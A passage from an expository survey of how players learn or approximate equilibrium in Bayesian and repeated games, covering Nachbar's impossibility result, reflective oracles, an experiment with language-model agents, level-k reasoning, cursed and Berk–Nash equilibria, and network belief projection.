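| 3 | 2, 2.5 | Right | 2.5, 2 | Left |
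| 4 | 3, 2.5 | Left | 2.5, 3 | Right |

The pattern repeats forever, and the players never match. Each could have earned one half on average by tossing a coin.

Both players initially give every finite sequence of actions a positive probability. But the other player always takes the action that seemed less likely, so the probability each player initially gave to the actual sequence of *t* rounds is below 1/2ᵗ. This probability approaches zero as *t* grows, so neither belief contains a grain of truth. Each player's prediction approaches one half, although the other's next action is fully determined. The overall frequencies also approach one half, which is the game's mixed equilibrium, but the players are not in equilibrium in any round.

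A small change to one belief can break the cycle. Suppose player 1 also believes there is a 1 percent chance that player 2 alternates between left and right, starting with left. The players then match for the first time in round 4, and from round 6 on both always choose right.

### Nachbar's conflict

A grain of truth is hard to guarantee because the other player's strategy is itself a best response to a belief about the first player. One could simply assume that the two beliefs fit together, but that would assume much of the coordination that learning is supposed to explain. In papers published in 1997 and 2005, John Nachbar asked whether players could instead start with an open-minded set of strategies that they consider possible. Nachbar wanted the set to have three properties:

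- **Learnability:** If both players use strategies from the set, each learns to predict how play will continue.
- **Richness:** If the set contains a strategy, it also contains certain variations on it. The set of all strategies that depend on at most the last *k* rounds meets this condition, as does the set of all strategies that a computer could carry out.
- **Consistency:** The set contains a best response to each player's belief.

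Nachbar proved that no beliefs achieve all three in large classes of repeated games. In the matching example, the set of strategies with fixed probabilities is learnable and rich. But a player who believes the other player uses such a strategy responds to past frequencies, so its own probabilities are not fixed. Similarly, a player who believes the other player remembers at most *k* rounds must remember more than *k* rounds to best respond.

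*The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (Norman, 2022) explains the reasoning behind the general result. For any strategy without randomization that player 1 might use in the matching game, a rich set of strategies contains one for player 2 that mismatches player 1 in almost every round. Nachbar calls this strategy an "evil twin". If the set is also learnable, player 1 learns to predict the evil twin's actions and would then want to change its own. Player 1's original strategy is therefore not a best response after every history, and the same argument applies to every other strategy in the set.

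This argument works however patient the players are, as long as the most a player can guarantee itself with a definite action is less than its minmax payoff. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can hold it to when it best responds. In the matching game, a definite action guarantees nothing, while the minmax payoff is one half. This version of the result doesn't cover the pricing game, because a firm can guarantee itself 1 by cutting, and its rival can hold it to 1 by cutting too. Nachbar has another version for less patient players that covers more games.

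The result limits which beliefs are possible but does not prove that learning fails. *Belief Learning* points out that variants of fictitious play converge in many games even though they are inconsistent in Nachbar's sense.

### Private payoffs that never change

Suppose next that chance draws each player's payoff function once, before the first round, and that each player sees only its own. The draws are independent, and both players know the probabilities. As in any Bayesian game, a strategy specifies how the player would act under each payoff function it might have.

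Kalai and Lehrer's approach still works if there are only finitely many possible payoff functions. A player who learns to predict the other's actions eventually predicts them as well as if it knew the other's strategy and payoffs. When both players learn to predict this well and best respond, play converges to an equilibrium of the game they are actually playing.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that Bayesian learners can fail to reach equilibrium when payoffs vary continuously. In equilibrium, players in matching pennies randomize only because they are exactly indifferent between heads and tails. If a small private amount, drawn from a continuous range, is added to each payoff, a player who cares only about the current round will almost never be exactly indifferent, so it chooses heads or tails with certainty. When both players do this, their play cannot converge to an equilibrium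 that requires both to randomize.

The players' actions may still look random to anyone who doesn't know their payoffs. Each player keeps learning about the other's payoffs, but never enough to predict the other's next action with confidence. *Belief Learning* notes that this failure depends on players optimizing exactly. The argument no longer applies if they accept actions very slightly worse than the best one.

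According to *Belief Learning*, no uncoupled prediction rule, meaning one that does not depend on the other player's payoffs, lets players both best respond and learn to predict each other in every game. So a Bayesian player's prior must in effect take the other player's payoffs into account, and a player with only local beliefs may have no basis for such a prior.

### Learning only what optimal play produces

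Norman argues that Nachbar's learnability condition is stricter than necessary. In the matching game, the evil twin also earns nothing. Two players who predicted each other well and best responded would not mismatch forever, so they do not need to be able to learn permanent mismatching. Norman therefore requires players to learn only the play that their own approximately optimal strategies produce. If they can learn this play and their strategies are consistent, their play eventually approximates a Nash equilibrium.

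Under this weaker condition, a conflict arises only if the opponent hurts the player while doing well for itself. Norman calls such an opponent an "evil genius". In the matching game, a player who always chooses left earns 1 if the other player best responds, above the minmax payoff of one half. In matching pennies, where winning is worth 1 and losing 0, a player whose opponent best responds to its action earns 0, below one half.

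Norman proves that the conflict remains in games where every definite action leaves both players below their minmax payoffs in this way, provided the players care little enough about the future. These games include matching pennies and rock–paper–scissors, but not coordination games or the battle of the sexes, in which two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes.

For one kind of coordination game, Norman constructs beliefs and strategies that lead the players to coordinate. Both players know that the other's strategy depends on no more than a fixed number of past rounds, and they start with a uniform belief over all such strategies. If the limit is high enough, some approximately optimal strategies eventually have the players randomize until they match and then keep matching. The two players using fictitious play above never randomize, so they stay in their cycle.

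The players need to know the limit on memory. Norman proves only that suitable strategies exist, so other players with the same beliefs might choose different ones.

### Solutions that use a reflective oracle

If two players each try to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) avoids this with a hypothetical device that programs can consult about one another, including programs that consult the same device.

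A reflective oracle takes a number *p* and a program that outputs 0 or 1. It answers 1 if the program outputs 1 with probability above *p*, and 0 if the program outputs 0 with probability above 1 − *p*. In all other cases, including when the probability of 1 is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

This freedom prevents a paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal chances, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so the oracle may answer randomly. Players in matching pennies randomize for a similar reason.

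Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct a set of strategies that contains every strategy an ordinary computer could carry out, and also best responses to a wide range of beliefs about the set. A player can therefore consider every strategy in the set possible and still have a best response in the set.

Leike and colleagues also studied players who do not know the rules of the game. Bayesian players may never learn the rules, because a player who thinks an action might do permanent damage will not try it. Players explore more if they use Thompson sampling, in which each player draws one hypothesis at random from its current belief, acts for a while as if it were true, and then draws again. The researchers proved that if all players do this, they converge to approximate Nash equilibria in any computable game, even if they do not know at the start which game they are playing.

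Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, which concerns Bayesian players who know the repeated game. They prove that such players also converge to approximate equilibrium if their beliefs cover the strategies computable with a reflective oracle.

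Both papers rely on a reflective oracle, which no program can compute. The oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to its answers. Someone who stops the program early gets an approximate answer but generally cannot know how accurate it is. All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues describe as selecting a commonly known solution to the players' beliefs about each other. The shared oracle therefore provides some of the coordination that Nachbar wanted players to do without.

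### Agents that sample from their beliefs

Language models often fail to choose the best response to the beliefs they state, and their answers to the same question vary at random. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) treats these models as agents that draw one hypothesis about the opponent's strategy from their current belief and best respond to it as if it were true.

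This costs little once an agent is nearly certain. If payoffs run from 0 to 1 and the agent gives probabilities p₁, p₂, … to its hypotheses, Kang proves that sampling lowers its expected payoff by at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …),

which is the chance that two independent draws would differ. With two hypotheses at 90 and 10 percent, the bound is 0.18. At 99 and 1 percent it is about 0.02.

Kang proves that if all players act this way, their play almost surely becomes close to that of an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the repeated game. The theorem makes several assumptions:

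- The game is outside the class for which Norman found a remaining conflict.
- Each player's belief contains a grain of truth.
- Each player considers only a finite menu of opposing strategies, which includes the actual one. Every strategy on the menu gives each action at least some fixed minimum probability.
- Actual play keeps providing evidence against the false strategies on the menu.

The third assumption presupposes much of what Nachbar found hard to achieve. It is also hard to reconcile with best responding, because players should almost stop taking inferior actions as they become certain, and no strategy on the menu does this. Kang suggests adding small random errors to the strategies, but a player who keeps making such errors never quite best responds.

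Kang extends the theorem to agents who do not know even their own average payoffs and learn about them from noisy private results. The agents must also consider only a finite number of possible payoff tables, including the true one, and each agent's private observations must eventually stop helping to predict future play.

To test these ideas, Kang had two copies of the language model Qwen 3.5-27B play five repeated games for 200 rounds, with 20 matches for each game and method. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the battle of the sexes, a game about price promotions, one about a helper and a recipient who may shirk, and one in which a seller chooses quality and a buyer decides whether to buy.

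Kang compared three methods. In the first, the model chose an action directly. In the second, it predicted the opponent's next move and then responded. In the third, it sampled a strategy for the opponent and compared possible replies by simulating future rounds. The table gives the percentage of play in rounds 161 to 180 that matched an equilibrium. The last two columns count only play that matched a cooperative equilibrium Kang had described to the agents.

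| Game | Direct choice, any equilibrium | Prediction, any equilibrium | Sampling, any equilibrium | Sampling, described equilibrium | Sampling, described equilibrium, unknown payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle of the sexes | 60.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 98.0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 60.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 | 98.0 | 71.2 |
| Price promotions | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.8 | 71.0 |
| Helper and recipient | 64.5 | 100.0 | 97.2 | 93.3 | 81.0 |
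| Seller and buyer | 0.0 | 100.0 | 89.8 | 93.5 | 73.8 |

When the payoffs were known, agents that chose directly never followed the described equilibrium. Agents that predicted only the next move followed it only in the prisoner's dilemma. With unknown payoffs, neither method scored above 5 percent in any game.

The high scores for reaching any equilibrium are less impressive because the measure accepts several outcomes, such as mutual cooperation and mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma. For the described equilibrium, Kang prompted both agents to "strongly expect" the opponent to follow it. The result therefore shows that the sampling agents could keep to an equilibrium once their expectations matched, but not that they could develop those expectations themselves. In the games with unknown payoffs, the set of possible payoff tables included the true one by design. The two agents were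 also copies of the same model, so their beliefs were probably more similar than those of independently developed agents would be.

### Types that change every round

In many Bayesian games, players meet repeatedly but have new types each time, as when bidders value each new object differently. *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2002) studies what players can learn in this case. The types in each round come from a fixed distribution that the players do not know. After acting, each player learns something about what happened, which may include their own payoff or the others' actions. Players know their own payoff functions but need not know anyone else's.

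If players learn from this information, they can settle only on beliefs that it does not contradict. Such a resting point is a self-confirming equilibrium. Each player has a belief about the distribution of types and another about the strategies that the other players use. Two conditions must hold for every type tᵢ that occurs and every action aᵢ that it takes. The action must be a best response to the player's beliefs, and for every observation *y* that the player might make,

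P̂(y | tᵢ, aᵢ) = P(y | tᵢ, aᵢ),

where P̂ is the probability according to the player's beliefs and P is the actual probability. Beliefs can be wrong as long as they predict the right observations. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player must be right about the others' strategies.

What players observe therefore determines how far the two kinds of equilibrium can differ. Dekel and colleagues show that if players see each other's actions, and each player's payoff depends on the others' actions but not on their types, every self-confirming equilibrium has the same strategies as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium under the true distribution of types. In the first quantity game, for example, firm 1 can learn firm 2's average output from experience and best respond to it. Players also learn enough if they see their own payoffs and every combination of types and actions gives them a different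 payoff. If they observe nothing, they can settle on almost any strategy that is not plainly bad.

Players can fail to reach equilibrium if their payoffs depend on the others' types and they see only actions. In one of the paper's examples, a row player and a column player each choose +1 or −1. The row player's type is +1 with probability 2/3 and −1 with probability 1/3. The row player's payoff is its type multiplied by its action, so its best action always equals its type. The column player's payoff is the product of the row player's type and both players' actions.

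| Row's type | Row's action | Row's payoff | Column's payoff from +1 | Column's payoff from −1 | Actual probability | Column's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1/3 | 0 |

In the only Bayesian Nash equilibrium under the true distribution, the column player chooses +1 and always earns 1. But suppose it believes that the row player chooses +1 whenever its type is −1, and tosses a coin when its type is +1. It expects the row player to choose +1 with probability 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3, which matches what it sees. It also expects an average payoff of 1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3 = −1/3 from choosing +1 itself and 1/3 from choosing −1. It therefore chooses −1 and loses 1 in every round, without seeing anything that contradicts its belief.

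The column player's belief about the distribution of types is correct, but its belief about the row player's strategy is wrong. It would reject this wrong belief if it knew the row player's payoffs and expected the row player to act rationally. It would also discover the mistake if it could see its own payoffs, since it expects to win two thirds of the time and never wins.

Learning can also upset an equilibrium that depends on players having different priors. In another example, one player sees whether the state is left or right and always announces it truthfully. Two other players can each take a safe payoff of 3/4 or bet on the announcement, winning 1 if right and 0 if wrong. One can bet only on left and the other only on right. If each thinks its own side has a probability of 0.9, both bet, and this is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium with different priors. But if the two states are equally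 likely and the players hear the announcements, both learn that betting yields only 1/2 on average and take the safe payoff instead.

Dekel and colleagues conclude that a Nash equilibrium without a common prior is hard to justify as the result of learning. They also doubt that players could reach one by reasoning alone, because of the computation and information this might require. But their analysis covers only which outcomes learning could settle on, and does not prove that it settles on any.

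How often types change matters too. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (2001), has an example with one player who can enter or stay out. Staying out gives a payoff of zero. The player is equally likely to be brave or timid, and the payoffs from entering are as follows.

| | State is left | State is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Brave** | 1 | 2 |
| **Timid** | 2 | −1 |

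The state is always left. The player doesn't know this and sees only its own payoff, but it knows that the state does not depend on its type. A brave player always enters, because entering is better than staying out in either state. If the player's type changes from round to round, it earns 1 whenever it enters as brave, which tells it that the state is left. It then enters when it is timid too, and earns 2. But if its type is fixed as timid and it believes that the state is right, it stays out forever and never learns that the state is left.

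## Best responses to local beliefs: the rules agents use instead

An agent that cannot find its equilibrium strategy can still choose the best action against whatever it expects the others to do. It then keeps one half of the definition of Bayesian Nash equilibrium, that each type maximizes its expected payoff given a belief. It drops the other half, that the belief must match the others' actual strategies. The procedure has four steps:

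1. Form a belief μ(a₋ᵢ, θ) about the others' actions a₋ᵢ and the state θ, meaning whatever else affects the payoff.
2. For each available action aᵢ, compute the expected payoff Σ μ(a₋ᵢ, θ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ, θ).
3. Take the action with the highest result.
4. If the game is repeated, revise the belief in light of what happened and start again.

In the first quantity game, if firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 4 on average, firm 1 produces 4, and firm 2 responds by producing only 3.25 on average. Once firm 1 has seen enough of firm 2's output to expect 3.25, it produces 6 − 3.25/2 = 4.375. Firm 2's average then falls to 3.06, and firm 1 produces 4.469. Each revision removes three quarters of the remaining distance to firm 1's equilibrium output of 4.5, even though firm 1 never learns anything about firm 2's costs.

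With more than three firms, the same procedure fails if they all revise at once. Suppose four identical firms face a price that exceeds their unit cost by 12 minus their total output, so each produces 2.4 in equilibrium. If they all start at 2.5 and respond to each other's last outputs, each next produces 2.25, then 2.625, 2.06 and 2.91. The deviation from equilibrium grows by half each round, just as errors about demand doubled at each step with five firms. Eventually all four alternate between producing nothing and producing 6. They would converge if each moved only halfway toward its best response in every round, but with seven or more firms, moving halfway fails too.

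The second and third steps are usually easy to calculate. Explaining where the belief in the first step comes from is harder, especially when the players have never met.

### Level-k reasoning

In a level-k model, a player starts from a naive picture of the others and reasons a fixed number of steps from there. A level-0 player does not think strategically and may simply choose at random. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. If sᵏ is the strategy at level *k*, then

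sᵢᵏ(tᵢ) is a best response of type tᵢ to s₋ᵢᵏ⁻¹.

In *Level-k Auctions*, Crawford and Iriberri (2007) applied this idea to games with private information. Their level-1 and level-2 bidders understand the auction and maximize their expected payoffs, and their only mistake is using too simple a model of the other bidders. Each level depends only on the one below, so a player never has to solve for everyone's strategies together.

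In the pricing game, an ordinary firm should hold its price if its rival will hold with probability above one third. If level-0 firms hold or cut with equal probability, an ordinary level-1 firm holds. An ordinary level-2 firm A expects B to hold if B is ordinary and to cut if B is low-cost. A therefore puts the chance that B holds at one half, and holds too. Ordinary firms at every higher level also hold. But if level-0 firms always cut, firms at every level cut. The payoffs and the beliefs about types are consistent with both equilibria, so the assumed behavior of level-0 firms determines which one the firms play.

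More steps of reasoning do not always bring a player closer to equilibrium. In the first quantity game, suppose level-0 firms are equally likely to choose any output from 0 to 6, producing 3 on average. A level-1 firm 1 produces 4.5, which happens to be its equilibrium output. A level-1 firm 2 produces 3.75 on average, so a level-2 firm 1 produces 4.125.

Each step also requires more knowledge. At level 1, firm 1 needs only its own payoffs and a guess about firm 2's behavior. At level 2, it also needs firm 2's possible costs and their probabilities. At level 3, it also needs to know what each type of firm 2 believes about firm 1. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, note that a level-*k* action survives *k* rounds of the elimination that defines rationalizable actions, whatever the starting point.

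Crawford and Iriberri consider two kinds of level-0 bidder. One bids at random, and the other bids what its own information suggests the object is worth. In a first-price auction with values spread uniformly from 0 to 1, either kind leads level-1 and level-2 bidders to the equilibrium bid, but with other distributions it may not. Suppose there are two bidders, and the probability that a bidder's value is below *v* is *v*², which makes high values more likely. The equilibrium bid is then 2*v*/3. A level-1 bidder who expects random bids from 0 to 1 maximizes (*v* − *b*)*b* and bids *v*/2, as it would with uniform values, because its belief is about bids, not values. A level-2 bidder expects its rival to bid half its value, so a bid of *b* wins with probability (2*b*)², up to a bid of 1/2, which is certain to win. The level-2 bidder therefore makes the equilibrium bid of 2*v*/3 if its value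 is at most 3/4, and bids 1/2, which is less than that, if its value is higher.

In the related cognitive hierarchy model, which *M Equilibrium* (2018) sets beside level-k, players do not assume that everyone else is exactly one level below them. The share of players at level *k* follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ,

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!,

and a level-k player believes that the share of others at each lower level *h* is

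f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1)).

Under this distribution, level-k players are τ/*k* times as common as players one level below, so high levels quickly become rare. *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games* justifies this by arguing that each further step of reasoning puts more strain on working memory. Camerer, Ho and Chong, in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model*, suggest 1.5 as a default value of τ. A level-2 player then thinks that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. In the quantity game above, a level-2 firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 3.75 = 3.45 and produces 4.275 itself.

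Both models start from a single assumed belief. *S Equilibrium* (2023) illustrates the risk with two three-player games in which level-k gives identical predictions, but a much wider range of beliefs justifies the level-1 action in one game than in the other. A player whose belief differs somewhat from the assumed one might therefore still take that action in the game with the wider range but not in the other.

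### Ignoring what other players' actions reveal

Sometimes other players know something that affects a player's own payoff. For example, an oil company that wins an auction for a tract of land learns that its rivals were less optimistic about the oil. A company that ignores this when bidding will often pay too much, a mistake economists call the winner's curse.

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin modeled this mistake in 2005. A fully cursed player knows how likely the others' actions are, and how likely each state is given its own information, but treats the two as independent. If its belief is μ(θ, a₋ᵢ), it acts as if the belief were

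μᶜ(θ, a₋ᵢ) = μ(θ) μ(a₋ᵢ).

A partly cursed player maximizes its payoff against the mixture (1 − χ)μ + χμᶜ, where χ ranges from 0 for a correct best response to 1 for a fully cursed one.

In an example from Cohen and Li, the state is good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. Player 1 sees the state and joins a venture only if the state is good. Player 2 must decide whether to join without seeing the state. Player 2 gains 1 from joining if player 1 also joins. If player 1 stays out, player 2 loses 1 by joining in the good state and 5 in the bad state.

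Player 1 is absent only when the state is bad, so entering is worth 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × (−5) = −1/2 to player 2, who should stay out. A cursed player 2 also expects player 1 to be absent a quarter of the time, but thinks the absence is equally likely in either state. It therefore expects an average loss of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 5 = 2 from entering alone, values entering at 3/4 − 1/4 × 2 = 1/4, and enters. A partly cursed player 2 enters if χ is above 2/3. A level-2 player 2 stays out whatever level 0 does, because a level-1 player 1 takes part only in the good state and the level-2 player correctly accounts for this.

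This kind of curse does no harm if a player's payoff depends only on its own type and everyone's actions. The other players' private information then affects the player only through their actions, so the player has nothing else to infer.

Eyster and Rabin also required players to be right about how often the others take each action. Their cursed equilibrium is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium of a different game, in which each player's payoffs are averages over the state given its own type, so it is no easier to find in general. Cohen and Li argue that requiring correct beliefs about actions conflicts with the mistake players are assumed to make, since players with enough experience to know how others behave should notice that they keep losing money. Eyster and Rabin had defended the requirement as the result of learning from limited feedback, but Cohen and Li reply that many of the relevant decisions,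 such as buying a company, happen only once.

Cohen and Li therefore drop the requirement while still assuming that players make the mistake. They repeatedly eliminate every action that is not a cursed response to some belief about the remaining actions. The number of linear programs needed to find the surviving actions grows only polynomially with the size of the game, as it does for ordinary rationalizable actions. However, several actions may survive, and some are speculative bets that neither cursed equilibrium nor ordinary rationalizability allows, because the beliefs behind different players' bets cannot all be true at once.

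### Buying a company from a seller who knows its value

A clear example of a cursed response comes from a problem that Samuelson and Bazerman introduced in 1985. A company is worth *v* to its owner, who knows *v*, and 1.5*v* to a potential buyer, who knows only that *v* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The buyer makes a single offer *b*, and the owner accepts if *v* is no higher than *b*.

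The sale would always create value, yet the buyer should offer nothing. An offer of *b* succeeds with probability *b*/100. If it succeeds, *v* lies between 0 and *b* and averages *b*/2, so the company is worth only 0.75*b* to the buyer on average. The expected profit is

(b/100)(0.75b − b) = −b²/400,

which is highest at *b* = 0. Offers above 100 lose money too, since they pay more than 100 for a company worth 75 on average.

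A cursed buyer believes that the company is worth 1.5 × 50 = 75 whether or not the owner accepts. It maximizes

(b/100)(75 − b)

and offers 37.5. It expects an average profit of 14.06 but actually loses 37.5²/400, or about 3.5. With partial cursedness the offer is 150χ/(1 + 3χ), so even a buyer who is only half cursed offers 30.

The buyer has enough information to avoid this mistake. It can work out the right offer from its own payoff, its belief about *v* and the assumption that the owner will not sell at a loss, without knowing the owner's beliefs. The difficulty is imagining what an acceptance would mean before it happens. In games with several moves, players may find it easier to learn from actions they have seen. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022) models players who learn from observed actions but ignore what hypothetical actions would reveal.

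Experience can correct the offer or leave it unchanged, depending on what the buyer sees. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) compares several cases. If the buyer learns the value of every company, including those it fails to buy, it correctly concludes that companies are worth 75 on average, but it keeps offering 37.5 if it still ignores the link between values and acceptance. If it sees only the values of companies it buys, it finds after many offers of 37.5 that they are worth 28.1 on average and lowers its offer to 14.1. The companies it buys at that price are worth 10.5 on average, so it offers 5.3. Its offers continue to fall toward zero, which is the right answer, even though it has less information and its reasoning has not improved.

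This result depends on the numbers. If *v* is uniform from 50 to 100, the buyer should offer 100 and always buy, for an average profit of 12.5. A cursed buyer who learns the value of every company offers only 81.25. One who learns only the values of the companies it buys underestimates the rest and settles at an offer of 70.

### Sorting situations into classes

Between ignoring the link and understanding it fully, a buyer might notice that owners of valuable companies ask for more than owners of cheap ones, without knowing exactly how the asking price varies. Philippe Jehiel's analogy-based expectation equilibrium describes players of this kind. As *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* (2020) explains, a player sorts situations into classes, keeps track only of the others' average behavior in each class, and best responds as if they behaved that way throughout it. If σ(a | ω) is the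 actual probability of action *a* in situation ω, the player believes it to be

σ̄(a | ω) = Σ p(ω′ | class of ω) σ(a | ω′),

where the sum runs over all situations ω′ in the same class as ω.

Suppose the buyer distinguishes companies with *v* below 50 from the rest. For offers up to 50, only owners in the lower class accept, and the buyer thinks their companies are worth 37.5 on average whatever it offers. It therefore maximizes (*b*/100)(37.5 − *b*) by offering 18.75, and its loss falls to about 0.9. With ten equal classes, it would offer 3.75.

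| What the buyer takes a purchased company to be worth | Offer if *v* is 0 to 100 | Average profit | Offer if *v* is 50 to 100 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value at each offer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 12.5 |
| Average of all companies | 37.5 | −3.5 | 81.25 | 10.7 |
| Average of companies it has bought | 0 | 0 | 70 | 8 |
| Average within each of two equal classes | 18.75 | −0.9 | 90.6 | 12.1 |

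If each player's classes distinguish only what its own private information distinguishes, analogy-based equilibrium becomes fully cursed equilibrium. Most work assumes a set of classes, but in *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026), players choose their own classes based on noisy samples of past play and never make irrelevant distinctions. As the noise disappears, play approaches an analogy-based equilibrium with the finest classes available to them. If those classes separate every type, play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

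### The best fit within a wrong model

Esponda and Pouzo's Berk–Nash equilibrium covers cursed and analogy-based players as special cases. Each player considers a set of models, labeled by a parameter θ, which may all be wrong. A model gives a probability Q_θ(y) to each observation *y*, while the true probability under the players' strategies is Q(y). The player believes only in models that minimize

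E[ln(Q(y) / Q_θ(y))],

a standard measure of how badly a model fits, and best responds to that belief. If one of its models is correct, the result is a self-confirming equilibrium. If the observations also determine what the best-fitting model predicts for every action, it is a Nash equilibrium.

A player can have a crude model and still act correctly. Suppose firm 1 in the first quantity game does not know it has a rival. It thinks the price is θ minus its own output, plus noise, and estimates θ from the prices it sees. If firm 2 produces *m* on average, the estimate is θ = 12 − *m*. Firm 1 then maximizes q₁(θ − q₁) and produces θ/2 = 6 − *m*/2, which is its best response to firm 2. If both firms' outputs settle down, they settle at the equilibrium quantities.

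Suppose firm 1 also underestimates the effect of its own output, thinking each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.5. Its estimate becomes θ = 12 − *m* − q₁/2, and it maximizes q₁(θ − q₁/2) by producing θ. Firm 2 still produces 5.25 − q₁/2 on average. Solving these equations gives q₁ = 6.75 and *m* = 1.875. The average price is 3.375, just as firm 1 expects, so it would discover its mistake only by trying other outputs. The mistake raises firm 1's average profit from 20.25 to 22.78, because firm 2 responds to its large output by producing less. *Evolutionarily Stable (Mis)specifications* likewise finds that coarse analogy classes can benefit players by sustaining cooperation.

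Other wrong models lead agents to make bad choices. In an example from *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, a worker faces a tax whose rate rises with income. If the worker assumes that the tax is a fixed share of income, they learn the average rate and expect to pay it on the next dollar too. The rate on the next dollar is higher, so they work too hard. If they instead model tax as a straight-line function of income that need not pass through zero, they learn the correct rate on the next dollar and work the right amount, even though the true relationship is not a straight line.

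### Planning with models of other agents

An agent that acts over many steps can revise its model of the others as it goes. *Bayesian Markov Games with Explicit Finite-Level Types* (Chandrasekaran, Chen and Doshi, 2016) studies problems such as a robot and a human gathering food, some of which is too heavy for either to carry alone. The robot does not know whether the human is "robophobic", meaning that the human benefits less from working with it. Each player's type includes beliefs about the other's beliefs only up to a fixed depth, so neither has to reason through an endless chain of beliefs.

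If the robot sees the human take action aⱼ in physical state *s*, it updates its belief β about the payoffs *x* and the human's type θⱼ by Bayes' rule:

new β(x, θⱼ) ∝ Pr(aⱼ | θⱼ, s) × old β(x, θⱼ).

Suppose the robot thinks the human is equally likely to be friendly or robophobic, and that a friendly human helps with probability 0.8 and a robophobic one with probability 0.3. If the human helps once, the robot's probability that the human is friendly rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.3), or 0.73. If the human helps again, it rises to 0.88.

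The robot can then compare plans by their value. A plan's value is its expected payoff now plus γ times its expected value from the next step on, where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count. The robot calculates the later value using the belief it will hold after each possible observation.

If the robot assumes the probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, it needs only its own payoffs and a model of how each type of human behaves. Chandrasekaran and colleagues also require these probabilities to come from a human strategy that is a best response to the robot's. Their program rounds the probabilities in each strategy to a grid, then searches for a combination of strategies in which every type best responds. Limited depth makes this search smaller. For example, a robot that cannot distinguish two types of human can only evaluate strategies in which both types act alike. As a result,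 some Bayesian Nash equilibria are not equilibria for players with limited depth.

### Agents who see only part of a network

In a large network, a person may know their neighbors well but know little about who else those neighbors observe. To calculate an equilibrium, they would need correct beliefs about who observes whom across the whole network. Canen, Schwartz and Song (2020) call this requirement "highly unrealistic" in *Estimating local interactions among many agents who observe their neighbors* and model people as following a simpler rule.

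Player *i* chooses a number yᵢ and gets

yᵢ(τᵢ + βȳᵢ + ηᵢ) − yᵢ²/2,

where ȳᵢ is the average action of *i*'s neighbors and β, between −1 and 1, measures how strongly they affect *i*. Nearby players can see τᵢ, but only player *i* sees ηᵢ. The best response is

yᵢ = τᵢ + β × (the average action that i expects from its neighbors) + ηᵢ.

To form this expectation, player *i* assumes that its neighbors weigh people as it does. It expects each neighbor *k* to give their own type the weight that *i* gives its own, and to give any third person the weight that *i* gives that person. It also expects *k* to give *i* the same weight that *i* gives *k*. Canen and colleagues call this belief projection. It leads to explicit weights on *i*'s own type and on each neighbor *j*'s:

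wᵢᵢ = nᵢ / (nᵢ − β²λᵢ),

wᵢⱼ = βλᵢⱼwᵢᵢ / nᵢ.

Here nᵢ is the number of *i*'s neighbors, λᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 − βcᵢⱼ), and cᵢⱼ is the share of *i*'s neighbors who are also neighbors of *j*. The number λᵢ is the average of λᵢⱼ over *i*'s neighbors. If β is positive, neighbors who have more connections in common with *i* get more weight.

Suppose β is 1/2 and three people stand in a line, so that person 2 is a neighbor of both 1 and 3. The table gives the weights that person 1 uses.

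| | Own type | Person 2's type | Person 3's type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief projection | 1.333 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Best response to people who use belief projection | 1.143 | 0.571 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium when everyone sees every τ | 1.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

If every τ is 1 and every η is 0, person 1 chooses 2 both in equilibrium and under belief projection. If τ₃ then rises to 4, person 1's equilibrium action rises to 2.5, because person 3 affects person 2. Under belief projection, person 1 still chooses 2, because person 1 gives person 3 no weight and assumes that person 2 doesn't either.

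Canen and colleagues prove that the two sets of weights agree if the network consists of separate groups in which everyone is connected to everyone else. The members of each group are then in identical positions, so they are right to assume that the others weigh people as they do. In other networks, players can best respond to people who use belief projection, then to people who best respond in that way, and so on. Their strategies approach the equilibrium as the number of steps grows, but with each step they need to know about parts of the network further from themselves.

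### Which rules still need a fixed point

Several of these concepts require players to be right about less but still tie their beliefs to actual play. *Learning, Misspecification, and Cognitive Arbitrage in Linear-Quadratic Network Games* (2026) describes this circularity for Berk–Nash equilibrium on a network. Each player's action must be optimal given the player's simplified model of the others' combined influence, and that model must best fit the actions everyone takes. The actions and models must therefore be solved for together, like the two firms' quantities.

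| Rule | Source of the belief | Must it fit actual play? |
|---|---|---|
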